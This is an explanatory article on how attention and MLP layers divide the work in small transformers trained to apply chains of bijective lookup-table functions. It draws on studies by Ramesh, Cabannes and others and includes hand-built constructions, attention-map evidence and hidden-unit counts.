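# How attention and MLP layers divide the work when transformers apply composed bijective functions

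## The task and the parts of a transformer it tests

A transformer is the type of neural network behind current language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which may be words, letters or other symbols, and predicts the next one. The sequence passes through a stack of two kinds of layers. Attention layers copy information from one place in the sequence to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each place. It is hard to work out which kind of layer did what in a large language model, partly because nobody can list the steps a correct answer requires. So researchers also train small transformers on artificial tasks whose steps they define. One such task is to apply a chain of functions to a string of symbols. Experiments on this task suggest that the layers divide the work unusually cleanly, with attention fetching the name of the current function and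 the MLP layers looking up its result.

The functions are bijections. A bijection pairs each symbol with exactly one output symbol, and no two symbols share an output, so one can always undo it. Here are two bijections, F and G, on four symbols:

| Symbol | Output of F | Output of G |
|---|---|---|
| a | c | d |
| b | a | c |
| c | d | a |
| d | b | b |

In the prompt F G b d c, F and G are operator tokens, each of which names one function to apply. The data tokens are b, d and c, and each function acts on each of them separately. F turns b d c into a b d, and G then turns a b d into d c b. The order of the operators matters, since the prompt G F b d c gives the intermediate output c b a and the final output d a c.

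The tables follow no rule. Knowing what F does to a and b doesn't reveal whether it sends c to d or to b, so a learner has to memorise the entries. Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018) chose arbitrary tables for this reason when they introduced the task in *Memorize or generalize?*. A single lookup takes only rote memory, so if a network has learned the separate tables but fails on combinations of them, the combining must be what it fails at. Their task used eight tables over the eight possible strings of three bits, and the 64 ordered pairs of those tables.

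### Chains of five functions

Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, a paper they first posted in 2023, made the task much bigger. Their alphabet has ten symbols. Each prompt holds five operator tokens followed by six data tokens, which the experimenters drew at random with repeats allowed. Ten symbols admit 10! = 3,628,800 different bijections, of which a given model has to learn twenty, together with the identity function, which leaves every symbol as it is. That makes 21 functions. (They also tried functions that rearrange the six positions and leave the symbols alone, and these behave differently.)

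The twenty bijections fall into five groups of four, one group for each position in the chain. Write $F^{(l)}_i$ for the $i$-th function of the group that belongs to position $l$. A typical chain is then

$$F^{(5)}_3 \circ F^{(4)}_3 \circ F^{(3)}_2 \circ F^{(2)}_4 \circ F^{(1)}_1(x),$$

which mathematicians read from right to left, although the operator tokens in the prompt run from left to right in the order of application. When every function stands at the position of its own group, the chain is in-order. With four functions plus the identity available at each of five positions, there are $5^5 = 3{,}125$ in-order chains. The identity is there to allow for shorter chains: one with three identities in it really applies only two functions. If any of the 21 functions may stand anywhere, the number of chains rises to $21^5 = 4{,}084{,}101$, and nearly all of these are out-of-order. Ramesh and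 colleagues measure how far out of order a chain is by its displacement, the number of positions at which the function comes from the wrong group.

The same chain of functions can appear in two formats. In the step-by-step format, the model writes the result of each function in turn, so after the prompt F G b d c it writes a b d and then d c b. In the direct format, it writes only the final result, d c b. With five functions and six data tokens, the step-by-step model writes thirty symbols and uses a separate pass through all its layers for each one, so each pass has to apply only one function. The direct model writes six symbols and must apply all five functions within a single pass. Direct models do far worse on bijections. The figures below are for the step-by-step format unless otherwise noted.

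The experiments repeatedly use two kinds of training set. A "random" set contains a varying number of in-order chains picked at random from the 3,125. The "base" set contains the 21 chains in which at most one function differs from the identity, so it includes every function in its proper position but never combines two non-identity functions. It serves as a control for whether learning the functions separately is enough to compose them. The training data always totals 100,000 sequences, so when there are few distinct chains, each is applied to very many strings.

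### What the step-by-step models can do

How a network does this would be of little interest if it had only memorised its training chains, so Ramesh and colleagues tested each model on all the in-order chains, with 1,000 new strings per chain. They scored each of the last six symbols separately, so guessing would give 10% accuracy.

| Chains in the training set | Accuracy over in-order chains |
|---|---|
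| 21 base | 14% |
| 21 base and 5 random | 76% |
| 21 base and 10 random | 93% |
| 25 random | 75% |
| 50 random | 98% |
| 100 random | 100% |

One hundred chains, about 3% of the total, were enough for the model to generalize to the rest. The base model, which served as the control, failed to generalize this way. It was perfect on single functions, but its accuracy was 47% on chains with two real functions, 14% on chains with three, and at or near chance beyond that. Having each function in memory did not by itself enable the model to feed one result into the next, but adding ten longer chains to the base set was nearly enough.

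The lower figures in the table deserve some caution. In another sweep by the same researchers, 25 random chains gave 93%, compared with 75% in the main experiment, and 60 chains did slightly worse than 50. With so few chains, the results presumably depend heavily on which ones are drawn. In the 25-chain model of the main experiment, average accuracy on the chains containing a given function ranged from 48% to 88%, depending on the function. Chain length also mattered, as models generalised to most in-order chains only if they had trained on chains with at least three real functions.

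Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) got similar results in a stricter retest, *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*. They trained three-layer transformers on six random bijections over the 26 letters and counted an answer as correct only if the whole output string was correct. They also noted that Ramesh and colleagues had averaged accuracy over training chains and new chains together. This can make little difference for the step-by-step models, because 100 training chains out of 3,125 can raise the average by about three points at most. In the retest, step-by-step models were near-perfect on unseen chains with the same number of real functions as in training. But these models had trained on 80% of the possible chains, which made the test much easier than that of Ramesh and colleagues, who trained on 3%. Accuracy dropped when the number of real functions differed a lot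 from the number in training, which Pruthi and colleagues attributed mainly to functions appearing in positions and next to neighbours that had been rare in training.

Position matters even more for out-of-order chains. The model trained on 100 in-order chains got every in-order chain right, but its accuracy fell to between 11% and 13% when even one function was in the wrong place. In principle, the whole task reduces to 210 facts, one for each of ten symbols under each of 21 functions. A model that could apply the function each token stands for, wherever it appeared, would have got all four million chains right, so this one had learned something narrower. The restriction comes from the training data, not the architecture. When the same four bijections were available at all five positions, training on 50 random chains gave 100% accuracy on every possible chain of those bijections. Adding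 100 out-of-order chains to the original training mix also helped, but only partly. Accuracy on chains of five real functions was then 74% with none displaced and 48% with all displaced.

Ramesh and colleagues also ran the task on LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and stores what it has read in a fixed-size memory. The best reached 100% on the 50 chains they trained on but no more than 28.8% on other in-order chains. Placing each operator token immediately before the output it governs, so that the network had less to remember, raised the best score to 88.5%, with 100 training chains. Ramesh and colleagues take this as a sign that attention accounts for the difference between LSTMs and transformers.

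That reading doesn't seem to hold in general, because which architecture does better depends on the setup. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2022), in *CTL++*, split a set of bijections into two groups, trained networks on chains that alternated between the groups, and tested them on chains from within one group. A bidirectional LSTM scored 95% on the within-group chains, and a transformer scored 21%. LSTMs can sometimes learn to compose lookup tables too. Of the 50,000 that Liška and colleagues trained, about 2% got more than 80% of the held-out cases right.

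### Attention, MLP layers and the residual stream

To say what each kind of layer contributes, one needs a little of the transformer's arithmetic. Every token enters as a vector, a list of numbers that the model looks up in an embedding table, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. In the main model of Ramesh and colleagues these vectors have 120 entries. From there on each position keeps a running vector, to which every layer adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: layers have no other way to pass anything on, and what one layer has added stays there until another cancels it. If $h_{\ell-1}$ stands for the residual stream before layer $\ell$, then, leaving out some rescaling,

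$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

A "layer" here is a block with attention followed by an MLP. The main model has twelve layers, but a one-layer model also generalises to new in-order chains, which makes it convenient to study.

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes three vectors from the residual stream at every position: a query, a key and a value. The query at position $t$ expresses what that position is looking for, and the key at position $s$ what is on offer there. The head compares the two by a dot product and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

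$$A_{t,s} = \operatorname{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output at } t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, v_s.$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $W_O$ is a matrix that writes the result back into the residual stream. The condition $s \le t$ keeps a position from reading later tokens. A map of the weights $A_{t,s}$ shows which positions a head reads from. Elhage and colleagues stress that what the head copies is a separate matter, which depends on the values and on $W_O$.

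An MLP layer has a simpler form. At position $t$ it computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h_t) = W_2\, \sigma(W_1 h_t + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $W_1$ expands the vector (from 120 to 480 entries in the main model), $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that it applies to each entry, and $W_2$ brings the result back to the original size. The only input is $h_t$. The same weights operate at every position, and nothing from any other position comes into the formula. Only attention moves information between positions; an MLP layer works on one position at a time, with whatever attention has already brought there.

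After the last block, the model multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns these scores into next-token probabilities. In the models of Ramesh and colleagues, the embedding table also serves as the unembedding matrix.

In the earlier prompt F G b d c, the model has reached the last token, c, and should write a next, because F sends b to a. The residual stream at c starts with the vectors for c and its position. It contains neither F nor b, and no MLP layer can bring them in from other positions.

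Ramesh and colleagues propose that the model handles each such step in two stages: the attention layers select which function to apply, and the MLP layers execute it. On this hypothesis, attention copies the operator token F and the data token b to the current position, an MLP layer converts the pair (F, b) into a, and the unembedding matrix reads off the result. The model repeats this with F and d for the next symbol, and with G and a once it has written out a b d. The hypothesis is a more specific version of a rule of thumb that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give for transformers in general in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that attention mainly routes information and MLP layers often transform it or retrieve stored facts. The architecture practically requires attention to do the selecting, because only attention can fetch the operator token, but it does not require the MLP layers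 to execute the function. An attention head multiplies everything it copies by fixed matrices, and a fixed matrix can be enough to turn each of ten symbols into another, so a head could in principle apply a bijection as it copies. Experiments are needed to show whether trained models leave that work to the MLP layers.

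## How attention finds the operator for the current step

Before they looked inside a trained model, Ramesh and colleagues chose the weights of a one-layer transformer by hand and proved that it solves a small version of the problem. The attention part of this construction shows one way to find the operator for the current step, which we can compare with what a trained model does.

### A transformer with hand-chosen weights

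The small version has three operator tokens and one data token. An example is the prompt F G F b, with the functions F and G from the table in the previous section. F sends b to a, G sends a to d, and F sends d to b, so the model should write a d b. It writes a after reading b at position 4. The a becomes the token at position 5, where the model writes d, and the d becomes the token at position 6, where it writes b. Each of these three positions already holds the symbol to transform, but the operator to apply is at position 1, 2 or 3.

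Every token enters the construction as a one-hot vector, which has a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. One block of entries belongs to the data symbols and another to the operators, so the two kinds of token never overlap. Each column of the input matrix $Z$ consists of such a vector with a position vector $p_t$ underneath. The attention layer is a simplified one that has no softmax:

$$\mathrm{Attn}(Z) = (KZ)\,(M \odot Z^\top Q Z).$$

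The product $Z^\top Q Z$ contains a score for every pair of positions. The mask $M$ multiplies it entry by entry and sets the scores for later tokens to zero. $KZ$ is the content that the layer copies. (Despite its name, the matrix $K$ does the work of the value and output matrices in a standard attention head.)

Ramesh and colleagues choose $Q$ so that it ignores the tokens and compares only the position vectors, which makes the score between positions $s$ and $t$ equal to $p_s \cdot p_t$. Positions 1, 2 and 3 get three vectors of length one at right angles to each other. Positions 4, 5 and 6 then get the same three again, so $p_4 = p_1$, $p_5 = p_2$ and $p_6 = p_3$. (The text of the proof pairs $p_i$ with $p_{i+4}$, but this must be a slip, because the matrix in the theorem requires $p_{i+3}$.) With $I$ for the 3×3 identity matrix, the scores before and after masking are

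$$Z^\top Q Z = \begin{pmatrix} I & I \\ I & I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M \odot Z^\top Q Z = \begin{pmatrix} I & I \\ 0 & I \end{pmatrix}.$$

Column $t$ of the masked matrix shows which positions $t$ reads from. Column 4 has a 1 in rows 1 and 4, so position 4 reads from position 1 and from itself. Position 5 reads from position 2 and itself, and position 6 from position 3 and itself. Reading from itself adds nothing, because $K$ keeps the operator entries and sets everything else to zero, and a position with a data symbol has no operator entries to pass on. Attention therefore delivers the bare operator, and the residual connection adds it to the symbol that is already there:

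| Position | Token | Reads the operator at | Residual stream after attention | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | b | position 1 | b + F | a |
| 5 | a | position 2 | a + G | d |
| 6 | d | position 3 | d + F | b |

The MLP layer, whose weights the theorem also specifies, turns each of these sums into the next symbol.

The layer's attention scores depend only on position, so it doesn't matter that F occurs twice in this prompt. Position 5 attends to the second operator, whatever that operator is. The construction therefore works for any sequence of three operators, in-order or not.

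The task is harder in some respects for a real transformer. A softmax would make the weights at position 4 add up to one, so F would arrive at less than full strength, mixed with traces of the other operators unless the scores were large. A real model also adds the position vectors to the token vectors instead of keeping them separate. The proof establishes only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them.

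### Why the full task needs two fetches

The main simplification is the single data token, which means the symbol to transform is always at the current position. With several data tokens, as in the prompt F G b d c, the model is at c when it has to write F's output for b, two places back. After writing that output, it has to transform d, which is again two places back. With $m$ data tokens, the symbol to transform is $m - 1$ places behind the current token, or five places in the experiments with six data tokens. Attention therefore has to fetch a data token as well as an operator, and in those experiments it has to fetch the same operator for six positions in a row before moving on to the next.

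The residual stream at c already contains c, which does not affect what F does to b. If attention simply added b to it, the MLP layer would receive two data symbols with nothing to indicate which one to transform. A head can avoid this because its output matrix can write the copied symbol along directions that the original token vectors do not use. Ramesh and colleagues say their construction can be generalised to several data tokens, and any such version would have to solve this problem.

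### What the trained one-layer model attends to

The trained model in the comparison also has one layer. Ramesh and colleagues trained it on 50 random in-order chains of five bijections. They then fixed one chain, ran the model on 1,000 different data strings and averaged the attention weights into one map. Each row gives the weights for one position, where attention falls on the operator token for the current step and the data token that this operator should transform. The map has five blocks, one for each step of the chain.

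The attention map was the same for other choices of the operators, so the model presumably chooses where to read by position and not by content. This agrees well with the construction. The accuracy of one-layer models did not depend on the number of attention heads, so the two fetches do not seem to require separate heads.

When attention adds an operator and a data symbol into one vector, the MLP layer must still be able to identify both. This is easy in the construction because operator vectors are orthogonal to data vectors, so the dot product of b + F with the vector for b is 1 whichever operator F is. Training does not require this orthogonality, but Ramesh and colleagues found much the same arrangement when they computed the inner products between all pairs of token embeddings. The operator tokens were orthogonal to the data tokens, except for five tokens that all stand for the identity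 function. The pattern was similar in models with different numbers of layers and heads.

The embeddings also differ from the construction in a way that may be important. In the construction, all operators are orthogonal to one another, but in models trained only on in-order chains, the embeddings of operators in the same position group were related, so the groups appeared as blocks in the table of inner products. The construction would apply out-of-order chains correctly, whereas the twelve-layer model trained on 100 in-order chains failed when even one function was out of place. Something in the trained models must therefore depend on an operator's group, and the embeddings are one place where the groups are visible. We can't tell from the attention map whether such a model fails to fetch a displaced operator or fetches it but can't use it.

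Averaging can also hide differences between inputs. A head that read only the operator on half the strings and only the data token on the other half would give the same map as a head that always divided its weight evenly. Nor does the map show what the head copies from the places it reads. Because the map is only an observation, testing whether the answer depends on these two links would require changing them and checking the effect.

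The map also comes from a different model than most of the accuracy figures. Ramesh and colleagues considered the attention maps of the twelve-layer model too difficult to analyse, so they used the one-layer model instead. They suspect that deeper models spread the functions over several MLP layers, and that the attention heads in each block pass on the data when the prompt includes a function stored in that block. The one-layer map is not direct evidence for or against this hypothesis.

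### The iteration head: a causal test

Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) did change the attention links, in a closely related task. In *Iteration Head*, they trained small transformers to update a state once for every input symbol, $s_t = F(s_{t-1}, x_t)$, and to write out each state. Their main example is parity, where the inputs are bits and the state is 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd. The state starts at 0, so for the input 1 0 1 1, the model should write 1 1 0 1.

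Parity is a small case of applying a chain of bijections. An input bit of 0 leaves the state unchanged, and an input bit of 1 flips it. These are the only two bijections on the symbols 0 and 1. The input bits are therefore operator tokens, the state acts as a single data token, and the format is step-by-step.

Cabannes and colleagues used two other tasks. In the copying task, the new state is the current input bit, whatever the old state was. In the polynomial task, the symbols are the numbers from 0 to 10 and the rule is $s_t = s_{t-1}x_t + 1$ modulo 11. Every input except 0 gives a bijection on the symbols, while an input of 0 sends every state to 1.

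Their standard model had two layers, each with one attention head, and used vectors of 128 entries. They trained it on 1,024 random input sequences of each length from 1 to 32. An end-of-input marker separated the input from the states.

#### Finding step *t* when the length varies

Routing is harder here than in the task of Ramesh and colleagues because the input length varies. In their task, every prompt has the same length, so the current position alone determines which operator comes next. In this task, an input of $L$ bits occupies positions 1 to $L$ (not counting an opening token that names the task), the end-of-input marker is at position $L+1$, and the states follow. The model writes $s_t$ from position $L+t$, using the bit at position $t$. At position 39, it therefore needs bit 10 if the input has 29 bits, but bit 15 if the input has 24. Matching fixed position vectors, as in the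 one-layer construction, cannot select the right bit in both cases.

Cabannes and colleagues worked out how two layers can solve this:

1. The attention head in layer 1 reads from the end-of-input marker and copies its position, $L+1$, to the current position.
2. The MLP in layer 1 now has both positions available and subtracts them: $(L+t) - (L+1) + 1 = t$. For the tenth step with 29 input bits, this is $39 - 30 + 1 = 10$.
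3. The attention head in layer 2 uses the result as its query. The query matches the key at position $t$, and the head copies $x_t$ from there.
4. The MLP in layer 2 combines $x_t$ with $s_{t-1}$ to give the new state.

The current token is $s_{t-1}$, so the model does not have to fetch it. (At the first step, the marker itself stands for the starting state.) The circuit resembles the construction with one data token here. Cabannes and colleagues call the arrangement that brings $x_t$ and $s_{t-1}$ together an iteration head, although it takes two attention heads and an MLP layer. The arrangement does not depend on the rule $F$, so the same routing could serve any task of this form. Saying that "attention routes and the MLP computes" slightly oversimplifies the division of work, since the MLP in layer 1 computes which position to attend to.

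The trained models showed this pattern. In the parity model, every position after the input put its layer-1 attention on the marker, and the layer-2 head put its attention on bit $t$. For a given input length, the attention maps hardly varied between inputs. Cabannes and colleagues describe the standard deviation over all the data as negligible, so this model's average map is not a mix of different patterns.

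#### Changing the links

They then intervened on the attention maps. In one experiment they imposed the ideal maps, which keep the two predicted links and set all other attention to zero, and accuracy remained perfect. In the opposite experiment they removed one of the predicted links, either the layer-1 link to the marker or the layer-2 link to position $t$, and performance fell to near random in both cases. They don't give exact figures for the drop, but the contrast with the first experiment is clear without them. The trained model depends on both links and needs no other attention to do the task.

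In another experiment, Cabannes and colleagues tested whether the routing is separate from the rule. They took a two-layer model that had learned to copy, froze everything except the MLP in layer 2, and trained that MLP on parity. The model reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 epochs (passes through the training data). The attention weights learned for copying already fetch $x_t$, and the previous state is available at the current position, so only the last step, in the MLP, had to change.

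Cabannes and colleagues conclude that the second MLP computes the update rule, but the experiment shows only that it can do so when nothing else is free to change. They add that in more general settings, the MLP in layer 2, the value and output matrices of the layer-2 attention head, and the unembedding matrix implement the rule jointly. Attention can therefore read the operator from the right place and also transform it. The evidence that attention fetches the operator is much stronger than the evidence that it leaves the operator unchanged.

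A transfer experiment with no frozen weights supports the same conclusion. With inputs of at most 16 symbols, models that first trained on the polynomial task for 200 epochs learned parity in fewer than 30 more, while models trained on parity alone needed about 1,000. The attention pattern was already in place when the task changed, and the models reused it.

### Other circuits that solve the same task

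Training does not always produce an iteration head. Cabannes and colleagues counted how often a head put more than half its weight on the token it was predicted to attend to, over a range of embedding sizes and maximum input lengths. The layer-1 head learned to find the end-of-input marker almost every time, except when all the inputs were very short. The layer-2 head varied more, especially in models with small embeddings. The researchers attribute this to the subtraction, since a small vector has little room to represent two positions and align their difference with the right key.

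Some of the small models learned to make the subtraction easier. While reading the input, the layer-1 head copied each bit to the next position, so that a position held both its own bit and the one before it. The layer-2 head could then attend only to every second position, such as the even ones, and still recover every bit, which halves the number of positions the model has to tell apart. The original links also appeared in a three-layer model with two heads per layer, but several heads in different layers shared the work. The results on embedding size come from one training run per setting, and neighbouring settings sometimes gave rather different results, so they are better evidence of which circuits can arise than of how often each does.

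Parity also allows a shortcut that most chains of bijections do not. The order of the bits doesn't matter because any two flips cancel, so a model can add up all the bits and check whether the sum is odd. Attention can then spread evenly over the input without finding the bit for the current step. Cabannes and colleagues found that even a one-layer model could learn to write correct parity states, which implies a circuit very different from the iteration head. They chose the polynomial rule partly because its result depends on the order of the inputs. Order also matters in chains of arbitrary bijections. On the polynomial task, two-layer models that wrote out their states did clearly better than one-layer models, and better than two-layer models that had to give the answer at once.

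### Fetching by content, and competing operators

Attention can also find an operator by matching variable names. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studies a one-layer transformer with no position vectors. Its prompt consists of statements such as $x_1 = g_1(x_0)$ and $x_2 = g_2(x_1)$, followed by the values found so far. After writing the value of $x_1$, the model needs the statement with $x_1$ on the right-hand side, which attention can find by matching the variable's name. As in the task of Ramesh and colleagues, attention has to supply both an operator and a current value, and the trained models' attention maps have two diagonal bands, one for each.

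Huang and colleagues prove that gradient descent, the usual training method, arrives at this pattern. Their set-up makes this easier by letting attention compare only the variable names. In the simpler of their two cases, they also first train the MLP on single steps with attention held uniform, and then train attention on two-step chains with the MLP frozen. The result shows that attention can learn to find the operator for the current step once the MLP has learned to apply the functions. It is weaker evidence that a model would divide the work this way if it had to learn everything at once.

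The proof also shows a difficulty that arises when the functions include all the bijections on $n$ symbols. In the simpler case, such as rotations of a dial, exactly one function takes any given symbol to any other, so an operator fetched from the wrong place gives a wrong answer unless it happens to be the same operator. With all bijections, $(n-1)!$ functions send a given symbol to a given output, which is 24 out of 120 for five symbols. Attention can then land on the wrong operator and the answer can still be right, so training pushes attention less strongly towards the correct one. Huang and colleagues prove that a model trained on short chains of the dial-like functions generalises to much longer ones, but that with all bijections it generalises only to chains longer by a constant factor. Experiments with rotations of six symbols and all bijections of five agreed with this. Ramesh and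 colleagues use random bijections, two of which agree on a given symbol about one time in ten, but their chains always have five functions, so their results don't test the effect of length.

In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained larger transformers to multiply elements of a group, a set with an invertible multiplication, and to write out each intermediate product. One of the groups, $A_5$, has 60 elements. Multiplying by any fixed element is a bijection on those 60, so here too each input symbol stands for a bijection to apply to the current state. The researchers replaced the output of one MLP layer or one attention head at a time with its output on a different prompt. Replacing MLP outputs had large effects but replacing attention head outputs had little, which at first seems to contradict the importance of attention.

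One of the important components was the first MLP layer at the position of the current operator, earlier in the prompt. Its output can affect the next symbol only if attention carries it forward. Several heads probably carry the same information, so the model can manage without any one of them. Zhang and colleagues found particular heads that move information from the operator's position to the current position. With longer inputs, a second route appeared, in which information about the operators collects at the marker that separates the input from the states, and the model reads it from there. In the iteration head, by contrast, the marker supplies only its position.

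They also corrupted the text itself to test what a step depends on. False states earlier in the written chain made almost no difference as long as the most recent state was correct. When the most recent state was false, accuracy fell to 1.7%. A model that finds the right operator but applies it to the wrong state should score roughly this low, because a bijection never sends two different states to the same result.

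## How an MLP layer stores bijections as a lookup table

After attention copies the operator to the current position, the residual stream there contains the sum of the operator's vector and the data symbol's vector. In the running example, the sum is b + F and the correct output is a. Whatever vectors the model uses, the unembedding matrix can't produce the right answers directly from such sums.

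### Why a sum of two vectors is not enough

The problem appears even in the smallest case, which has only the symbols 0 and 1. Its two bijections are the identity, I, and the swap, S.

| Sum in the residual stream | Correct output |
|---|---|
| I + 0 | 0 |
| I + 1 | 1 |
| S + 0 | 1 |
| S + 1 | 0 |

This is the logical function XOR, or "exclusive or": the output is 1 if the operator is S or the symbol is 1, but not both. Suppose a linear readout gives each output a score, and let $D$ be the score for 1 minus the score for 0. Because the readout is linear, $D$ is a contribution from the operator plus a contribution from the symbol. It follows that

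$$D(I+0) + D(S+1) = D(I+1) + D(S+0),$$

since both sides add up the same four contributions. But the correct outputs require both terms on the left to be negative and both terms on the right to be positive. No weights can satisfy this, whatever directions the four vectors have.

The same thing happens with any two different bijections $F$ and $G$ on any number of symbols. A linear readout gives output $y$ the score $s_y(F) + t_y(x)$ when the operator is $F$ and the symbol is $x$. Wherever $F$ and $G$ differ, $F(x)$ has to score higher than $G(x)$. Now add up the scores of the right answers over all $x$, and compare the total with the same sum for $G$'s answers. A bijection produces every output exactly once, so the operator contributes $\sum_y s_y(F)$ to both totals and drops out. What remains is

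$$\sum_x t_{F(x)}(x) > \sum_x t_{G(x)}(x).$$

When the operator is $G$, the same steps give the opposite inequality. A linear readout can therefore apply one bijection, but it can't select between two based on the operator. The rescaling before the unembedding matrix doesn't help, because it multiplies all the scores by the same positive number. Some tasks without bijections are easier in this respect. In the copying task of Cabannes and colleagues, for example, the readout can ignore the old state.

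The argument assumes that attention only adds the operator vector, with weights that do not depend on which tokens it reads. Attention can do more than this because the softmax is nonlinear. *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* (2023) shows that a head can implement an MLP's hidden unit. In this construction, the head attends to the current token with score $x$ and a fixed token with score 0. The softmax puts a weight of $1/(1+e^{-x})$ on the current token, and if the head copies only the value $x$ from there, its output is $x/(1+e^{-x})$. This is the SiLU function, which many MLPs use as their nonlinear step. In the one-layer model of Ramesh and colleagues, however, the attention map was the same whichever operators the prompt contained, which suggests that the head only adds what it reads from fixed positions and that the MLP performs the nonlinear step.

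### One hidden unit for each table entry

The hand-built transformer of Ramesh and colleagues has an MLP layer that takes this step with the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The layer has one hidden unit for each pair of an operator $G$ and a symbol $y$. The first matrix, $W_1$, gives that unit a weight of 1 on the symbol $y$, 0 on its own operator $G$, and −1 on every other operator. All its other weights are 0, and it has no bias. When the residual stream contains $x + F$, the input to the unit is

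$$[x = y] - [F \neq G],$$

where a bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false. The result is 1 if the symbol and the operator both match, 0 if only one of them does, and −1 if neither does. After the ReLU, exactly one unit in the whole layer is active, the one for the pair $(F, x)$. Each unit is in effect a logical AND.

The active unit then writes $F(x) - x - F$ through the second matrix, $W_2$. The residual connection adds this to the $x + F$ already there, leaving only $F(x)$ for the unembedding matrix. Without the two subtractions, $x$ and $F$ would remain in the residual stream and score as high as the answer. The layer writes nothing at operator-token positions, which contain twice an operator vector and no symbol, so the input to every unit there is 0 or −2.

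The arithmetic is easier to follow with a bias of −1. Give the unit for $(G, y)$ a weight of 1 on $y$, a weight of 1 on $G$, and 0 on everything else. Its input is then $[x = y] + [F = G] - 1$, which has the same value as before at every position that holds a symbol. Take two bijections, P and Q, on three symbols:

| Symbol | Output of P | Output of Q |
|---|---|---|
| a | b | b |
| b | c | a |
| c | a | c |

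The MLP needs six hidden units. This is what they do when the symbol is b:

| Unit | Input for b + P | Input for b + Q | What it writes if active |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and a | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | b − a − P |
| P and b | 1 + 1 − 1 = **1** | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | c − b − P |
| P and c | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | a − c − P |
| Q and a | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 | b − a − Q |
| Q and b | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | 1 + 1 − 1 = **1** | a − b − Q |
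| Q and c | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 | c − c − Q |

For b + P, the only active unit writes c − b − P, so the output is (b + P) + (c − b − P) = c, which is correct. For b + Q, the output is (b + Q) + (a − b − Q) = a, which is also correct. Without the ReLU, the two matrices would combine into a single linear map, and the argument about sums would apply again.

This is a lookup table in a fairly literal sense. The rows of $W_1$ are the keys, and what each unit writes is the value stored under its key. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) gives the general form of this reading, which goes back to work by Geva and colleagues. If hidden unit $i$ has the key $k_i$ and the value $v_i$, then, leaving out biases, any MLP layer computes

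$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i \sigma(h \cdot k_i)\, v_i.$$

The construction is special because each key matches exactly one pair. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) uses a similar table to evaluate logical expressions. Attention combines an operator such as AND and its two operands into one sum, and the MLP looks up the operation's result in a finite truth table.

#### When attention is not perfectly sharp

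A trained softmax head will usually mix in a little of the wrong operators. If it delivers b + 0.9P + 0.1Q, the unit for P and b outputs 0.9, the unit for Q and b outputs 0.1, and the others stay at zero. The residual stream then contains 0.9c + 0.1a, where c still has the larger coefficient. The hand-built table therefore gives the right answer as long as the right operator gets more than half of the attention. With a smaller share it can fail, because several wrong operators may send the symbol to the same output, and their shares then add up.

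Some stored tables tolerate less noise in their inputs. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, measure this tolerance by the margin, which is how far the correct output's score exceeds any other output's score. They trained a transformer block without an MLP, froze it, and inserted a separately trained MLP that stored a set of facts. An MLP counts as storing all its facts if the smallest margin is above zero, but the complete model became accurate only when the margin was well above zero, because attention passes on somewhat noisy inputs.

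### How many hidden units training needs

The experiments have 21 functions and ten symbols, so the construction needs 21 × 10 = 210 hidden units. Ramesh and colleagues compared this with trained one-layer transformers of different sizes. Accuracy rose steeply with size, and the models needed at least about 500 hidden units. Ramesh and colleagues call this "not too far from our estimate" and conjecture that the additional units make it easier for training to find a solution.

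The comparison is rougher than it looks because the estimate depends on how one treats the identity. The identity has five separate tokens in the trained embeddings, and a full set of entries for each would bring the count to 250. A model might instead copy the symbol when it meets an identity token, which would leave 200 entries for the other twenty functions.

More seriously, the experiment changed the embedding size along with the number of hidden units. The MLP always had four times as many hidden units as the embedding had entries, so 500 hidden units went with vectors of 125 entries, while 210 would have gone with vectors of about 52. A step-by-step sequence has about 40 positions, and the model must also distinguish more than 30 tokens. Vectors of 52 entries can't give every position and token its own orthogonal direction, as the construction does for its tokens. A small model may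 therefore fail because its residual stream is too narrow, even if its MLP has enough units for the table.

Storage capacity is unlikely to be the bottleneck. Specifying one of the 3,628,800 bijections on ten symbols takes about 22 bits, so all twenty tables contain about 436 bits of information, while an MLP with 500 hidden units and vectors of 125 entries has 125,000 weights. This is equally consistent with the conjecture about optimisation and with a narrow residual stream being the bottleneck.

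#### Sharing units between entries

Ramesh and colleagues write that the number of hidden units "must be at least 210", but this holds only for a scheme with one unit per pair. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) calls that scheme "naive" and describes one that uses fewer units to compute the AND of every pair among $m$ variables. Each hidden unit takes input from a random subset of the variables and responds if at least two of them are active. Averaging all the units whose subsets contain two particular variables shows whether both are active. One unit per pair would take about $m^2/2$ units. If only a few variables are ever active at once, the number of units in the random-subset scheme grows only a little faster than $m^{2/3}$, though the results have small errors. The lookup task meets this condition because only one operator and one symbol are active in each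 sum.

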